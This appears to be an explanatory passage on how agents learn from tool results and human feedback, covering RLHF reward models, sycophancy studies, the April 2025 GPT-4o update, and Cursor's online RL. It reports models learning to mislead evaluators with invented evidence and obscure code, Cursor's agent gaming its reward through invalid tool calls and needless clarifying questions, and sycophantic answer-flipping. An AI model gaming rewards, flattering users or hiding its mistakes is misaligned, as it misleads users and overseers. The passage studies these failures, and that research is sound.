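An agent may also reach a wrong answer because a tool returned a false result. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested this with 31 mathematics problems and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A hidden program replaced at most one tool result per attempt with a plausible but wrong one, such as a single root for an equation that has two.

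When the models were not required to check their work, Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%. In a second group of attempts, the models had to review their reasoning and tool use before submitting an answer, and both got every problem right despite the false results.

Offering the models a checking tool was much less effective than requiring a review. When the models could choose whether to use a tool, accuracy was between 79% and 85%. They called a fresh copy of the model in only 7 of 54 attempts and a different mathematical check in 19 of 55. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi did not test requiring the models to use these tools every time, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of check works best.

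The mandatory review resembles the prompts that often led models to change right answers to wrong ones in the experiments on self-correction without new evidence, but here the models could run more calculations. In 39 of 55 attempts with a false result, they made a different tool call afterwards. In 11 others, they repeated the call and received the true value, because the program had corrupted only the first result.

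Errors from real tools are often harder to spot than these were, because the models could solve these problems without a tool. When Sonnet was given 88/5 as the value of 2*x*² − 2 at *x* = 3, it immediately worked out that the answer should be 16. A tool with a lasting fault would return the same wrong value on every call, so repeating the calculation would only appear to confirm it. The agent would need a different check, such as Haiku's when it factored an equation and substituted both roots back in.

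## People as the source of reward

Much of the work people give to agents, such as drafting an email or building a spreadsheet, has no executable test. A developer can instead turn the reaction of the person who reads or uses the result into a reward. That reaction depends on what the person noticed and how they felt about it, so it can differ from the work's actual quality even when the person is honest and careful.

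### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a paid rater | Which of two responses looks better | Before training, after a few minutes of reading | The user who needed the answer, and what happened when they used it |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked a response | Usually within seconds | Everyone who doesn't click |
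| Acceptance or edit | Whether the user kept the work | Seconds to hours later | People who stopped using the agent, and faults that appear later |
| Follow-up complaint | What the user thinks went wrong | In the next message | People who give up without a word |
| Expert verdict | Whether the attempt achieved the task | When the expert has time | Nearly all attempts, because an expert can grade only a few |

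Raters and users can't report faults they can't see. If an agent cancels the wrong flight in an airline's database and tells the customer everything is done, the customer may sincerely thank it. An expert who opened the database would catch the mistake.

Users also complain far more often than they praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, the user asked for another try and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. Another 40.4% were new requests, which are hard to interpret because people move on after both good and bad answers.

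### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers use comparisons mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters repeatedly choose the better of two responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores, so nobody has to read every response it writes during training.

The Bradley-Terry formula is the usual link between scores and choices. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

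1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes. Response A promises five days and cites a policy that doesn't exist. Response B correctly explains that the policy sets no time limit. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, so it predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer A.

The reward model gave B a 31% chance of being chosen. If the rater chooses B, the model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.31, or 1.17, compared with 0.37 if the rater had chosen A. Training reduces the penalty by lowering A's score and raising B's.

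But perhaps 60% of raters prefer A because it sounds more helpful and they don't look up the policy. The fitted scores then put A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More raters of the same kind would make that figure more precise, but the invented policy would still earn a higher reward than the truth.

By the earlier formula, raters approve a share *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* of a model's responses, where *p* is the share that are right and *a* and *b* are the raters' false acceptance and false rejection rates. Training on their scores can therefore increase approval by making the model right more often, which raises *p*, or by making its mistakes harder to notice, which raises *a*. On questions that are too hard for the model, the second may be easier to learn.

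### Training that made mistakes harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators and two 7-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The evaluators judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

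For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

The reading model learned from one of two reward models. One was fit to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. There weren't enough human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, which resembled the tests the students wrote for themselves.

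| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Evaluators approved more of the models' work mainly because they missed more mistakes. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Their error rate there also rose by more than their approval rate, so they apparently rejected more correct answers too.

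After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they had not become careless.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on ground truth instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The exact figures apply to small, older models and to evaluators with little time. An expert with a whole afternoon would probably catch more mistakes, but few developers can pay for that throughout training.

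### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

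Before release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have been an independent check, because users supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. The same problem arises when two graders share errors.

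OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, even when user trials look good.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Two studies from late 2026 show that much of models' sycophancy can arise before they are trained on people's preferences, the stage many researchers blame for it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished ones. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

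These models learned from published sets of comparisons, not from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a running product, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's account. They suggest that removing human approval from the reward would not be enough to remove sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models, which have only learned to predict text, already shifted toward an answer that someone endorsed in the prompt. They shifted more when that person was a professor than when the source was unreliable. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

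This seems to conflict with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, where base models gave up between 59% and 78% of their correct answers. But in that test, another language model wrote a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals with justifications and citations, so the base models may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the objection itself.

### Learning from accepted code

Programmers show whether they want a suggestion by using it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on this signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

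0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. Most of the benefit was fewer interruptions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

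Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself.

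Cursor also found two faults in the reward during training. It had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

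Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulator because they are trying to get work done. That is reasonable for faults that users can see and the company records. But both exploits took advantage of how the company turned users' reactions into numbers, and neither depended on fooling a user.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations after it was trained on tasks where it sometimes had to question a simulated user. Its developers added two automatic graders, one that penalized unnecessary content and one that penalized responses that withheld content, for example by asking a question instead of answering. They weighted each kind of flag the graders raised by how often it agreed with human labels, and the needless questions became less common.

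### Learning from conversations

A complaint can contain more information than the rejection of a suggestion, because it often describes what to change. Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite an unsatisfactory response after reading the user's follow-up, and then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests without a follow-up, a reward model ranked several responses using a summary of the user's past preferences. Both methods beat the alternatives the researchers tested at following instructions and suiting individual users.

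The first method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that test were simulated. They pointed out mistakes in mathematics solutions that people had already marked as wrong, so their complaints were based on real errors. In the real conversations, Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, and found such filtering essential. Their method therefore still relies on a reward model to decide which complaints to learn from.

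*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the complaint to find the words that caused it. In one example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for only YES or NO, the model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user repeats the instruction. The training signal for each token is

log(probability with the complaint in view) − log(probability without it)

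If the complaint lowers the probability of the word "water" from 50% to 5%, that word gets a signal of −2.3. The word "YES" keeps roughly the same probability, so training barely changes it. This assigns credit much more precisely than one reward for the whole response. But if the user is wrong, training may remove the correct part of the response just as precisely.

Users can also be too polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the effect of this on an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The agent shopped for simulated customers by day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. With ground truth as the judge, its average score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

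Kongsilp then used a separate model that judged only the customers' reactions. One version of this model counted it as approval when customers thanked the agent for trying after a failed attempt. In three of the five runs with that version, the agent trained on such attempts on the first night and scored almost zero the next day.

An improved version first decided whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though no more than 10% of their lessons came from failures. The judge now accepted only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline. The agent mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps, so other skills may respond differently.

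Reading customers' reactions correctly did not help when they could not see the outcome. On the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, 80% of the attempts that the improved judge accepted had failed, because customers thanked the agent without knowing what it had done to the database. A slightly larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. It still fell, to 13%, when the agent learned only from real successes, so false approval was not the only cause.

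### When a user objects

A user's objection could help an agent correct itself before it finishes a task, but only if the agent can tell a good objection from a bad one. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this with the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?*. Ten models answered classification questions, a simulated user challenged each answer, and the model then confirmed or changed it. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the user's teacher disagreed, but none explained why the answer might be wrong.

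Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so for every 100 questions it changed about nine right answers and between three and four wrong ones. Its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every wrong answer it changed.

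Newer models still give in to pushback, though often less than older ones. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers, depending on the model, when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

One overall rate can hide important differences between models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models, with and without the user's objection, to separate its effect from ordinary variation. On moral questions, they compared a user who stated the opposite opinion with one who mildly disputed the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the share of changed answers, for four of the models:

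| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A developer who tested only one kind of objection could easily pick the wrong model. The moral questions had no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems to see whether the models' changes to their answers were improvements. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. For most of the objections, at least 85% of its replies with new calculations ended with the right answer, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

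Whether an objection helps may depend on whether the model can check its answer, as with self-correction. In *Not One Belief* (2026), objections that gave no argument or evidence made models abandon right answers to short factual questions but did not make them correct wrong ones.

An agent that learns from users should treat an objection as a reason to check its work, not as proof of a mistake. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when it was shown next to the model's own answer. Before storing a user's correction as a lesson, a developer could have a fresh copy of the model compare the two answers without telling it whose they are.

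### Two uses for ten expert verdicts

An expert who helps set up an agent might have time to grade about ten attempts. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use those grades, with GPT-5.5 as the agent.

The first use of the expert verdicts was to improve an automatic evaluator in a system called SelfSuite. Before deployment, the agent's own model reads the public rules and tool descriptions and writes one to three LLM judges. The judges inspect each attempt and the state it left behind. If they reject it, the agent tries once more, and the system keeps the second attempt only if it passes or scores clearly higher. A program used six of the ten expert verdicts to propose changes to how the judges' scores are combined, and the other four to decide whether to adopt them.

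The other use was to give the agent lessons before deployment. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the memory method described earlier, wrote them from the ten graded attempts, and the agent then continued to learn without labels.

Asgari and colleagues simulated the expert with the benchmarks' own verdicts and gave each method ten per type of task, for example ten for airline requests. They ran five repeats of 50 new tasks, half from τ²-bench and half from AppWorld. The success rates, in percent, were:

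| Method | Expert verdicts | τ²-bench | AppWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | None | 74.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| SelfSuite | None | 78.4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| SelfSuite, adjusted evaluator | Ten | 79.2 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| ACE | None | 71.2 | 91.2 | 81.2 |
| ACE, lessons from graded attempts | Ten | 77.6 | 90.4 | 84.0 |

Adjusting the evaluator added 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.8) and starting with graded lessons added 2.8 (−4.6 to 10.2), so neither was clearly better.

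The evaluator's gain is less certain than it looks. Most of it came from AppWorld, where the program changed nothing because the judges already agreed with all four verdicts reserved for checking. The program adopted a change only for the retail tasks. The version without expert verdicts used newly written judges in each repeat, so luck in getting better judges could explain much of the difference. Four verdicts are also a weak test, since a judge that is wrong 30% of the time would still agree with all four about 24% of the time.

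The graded lessons helped ACE only on τ²-bench, which fits the earlier finding that labels added little on AppWorld. But the 6.4-point gain on τ²-bench varied so much between repeats that it could be due to chance.

SelfSuite's second attempt contributed more than either use of the verdicts. In a separate set of tests, removing the second attempt lowered success by 7.8 points overall and by 14.9 points on τ²-bench.

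Both methods took only ten accept-or-reject verdicts from the expert. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, an agent learned much more from corrections than from pass-or-fail verdicts, so an expert might contribute more in the same ten tasks by also explaining each failure.
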